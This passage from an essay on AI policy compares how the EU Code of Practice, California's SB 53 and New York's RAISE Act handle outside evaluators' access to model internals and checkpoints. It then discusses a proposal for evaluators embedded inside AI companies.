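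So the Code can, at least on paper, require access to a model's internals, although the company has considerable say in what counts as adequate. It covers training history only indirectly. Signatories must run lighter evaluations at chosen points during development, but they can do this themselves and don't have to give outsiders a series of checkpoints.

American state laws require disclosure more than access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Before releasing a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it could apply to a claim that a company used to play down such a risk. It does not give outsiders the right to examine a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect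 in January 2027, also focuses on safety plans and incident reports. Neither law requires developers to give outside researchers access to model internals or intermediate checkpoints.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive went further and outlined legislation for advanced AI with five elements, one of which is evaluators embedded inside the companies (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The September essay that began this campaign called for these evaluators to assess training processes as well as finished models. Such a law would answer part of Gyges's objection, because companies could no longer withdraw access at will. Whether it would help check claims like the one about X depends on details such as whether evaluators may choose their own questions and whether companies must keep their checkpoints, since an evaluator who arrives after the checkpoints are deleted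 can no longer find out when X formed.
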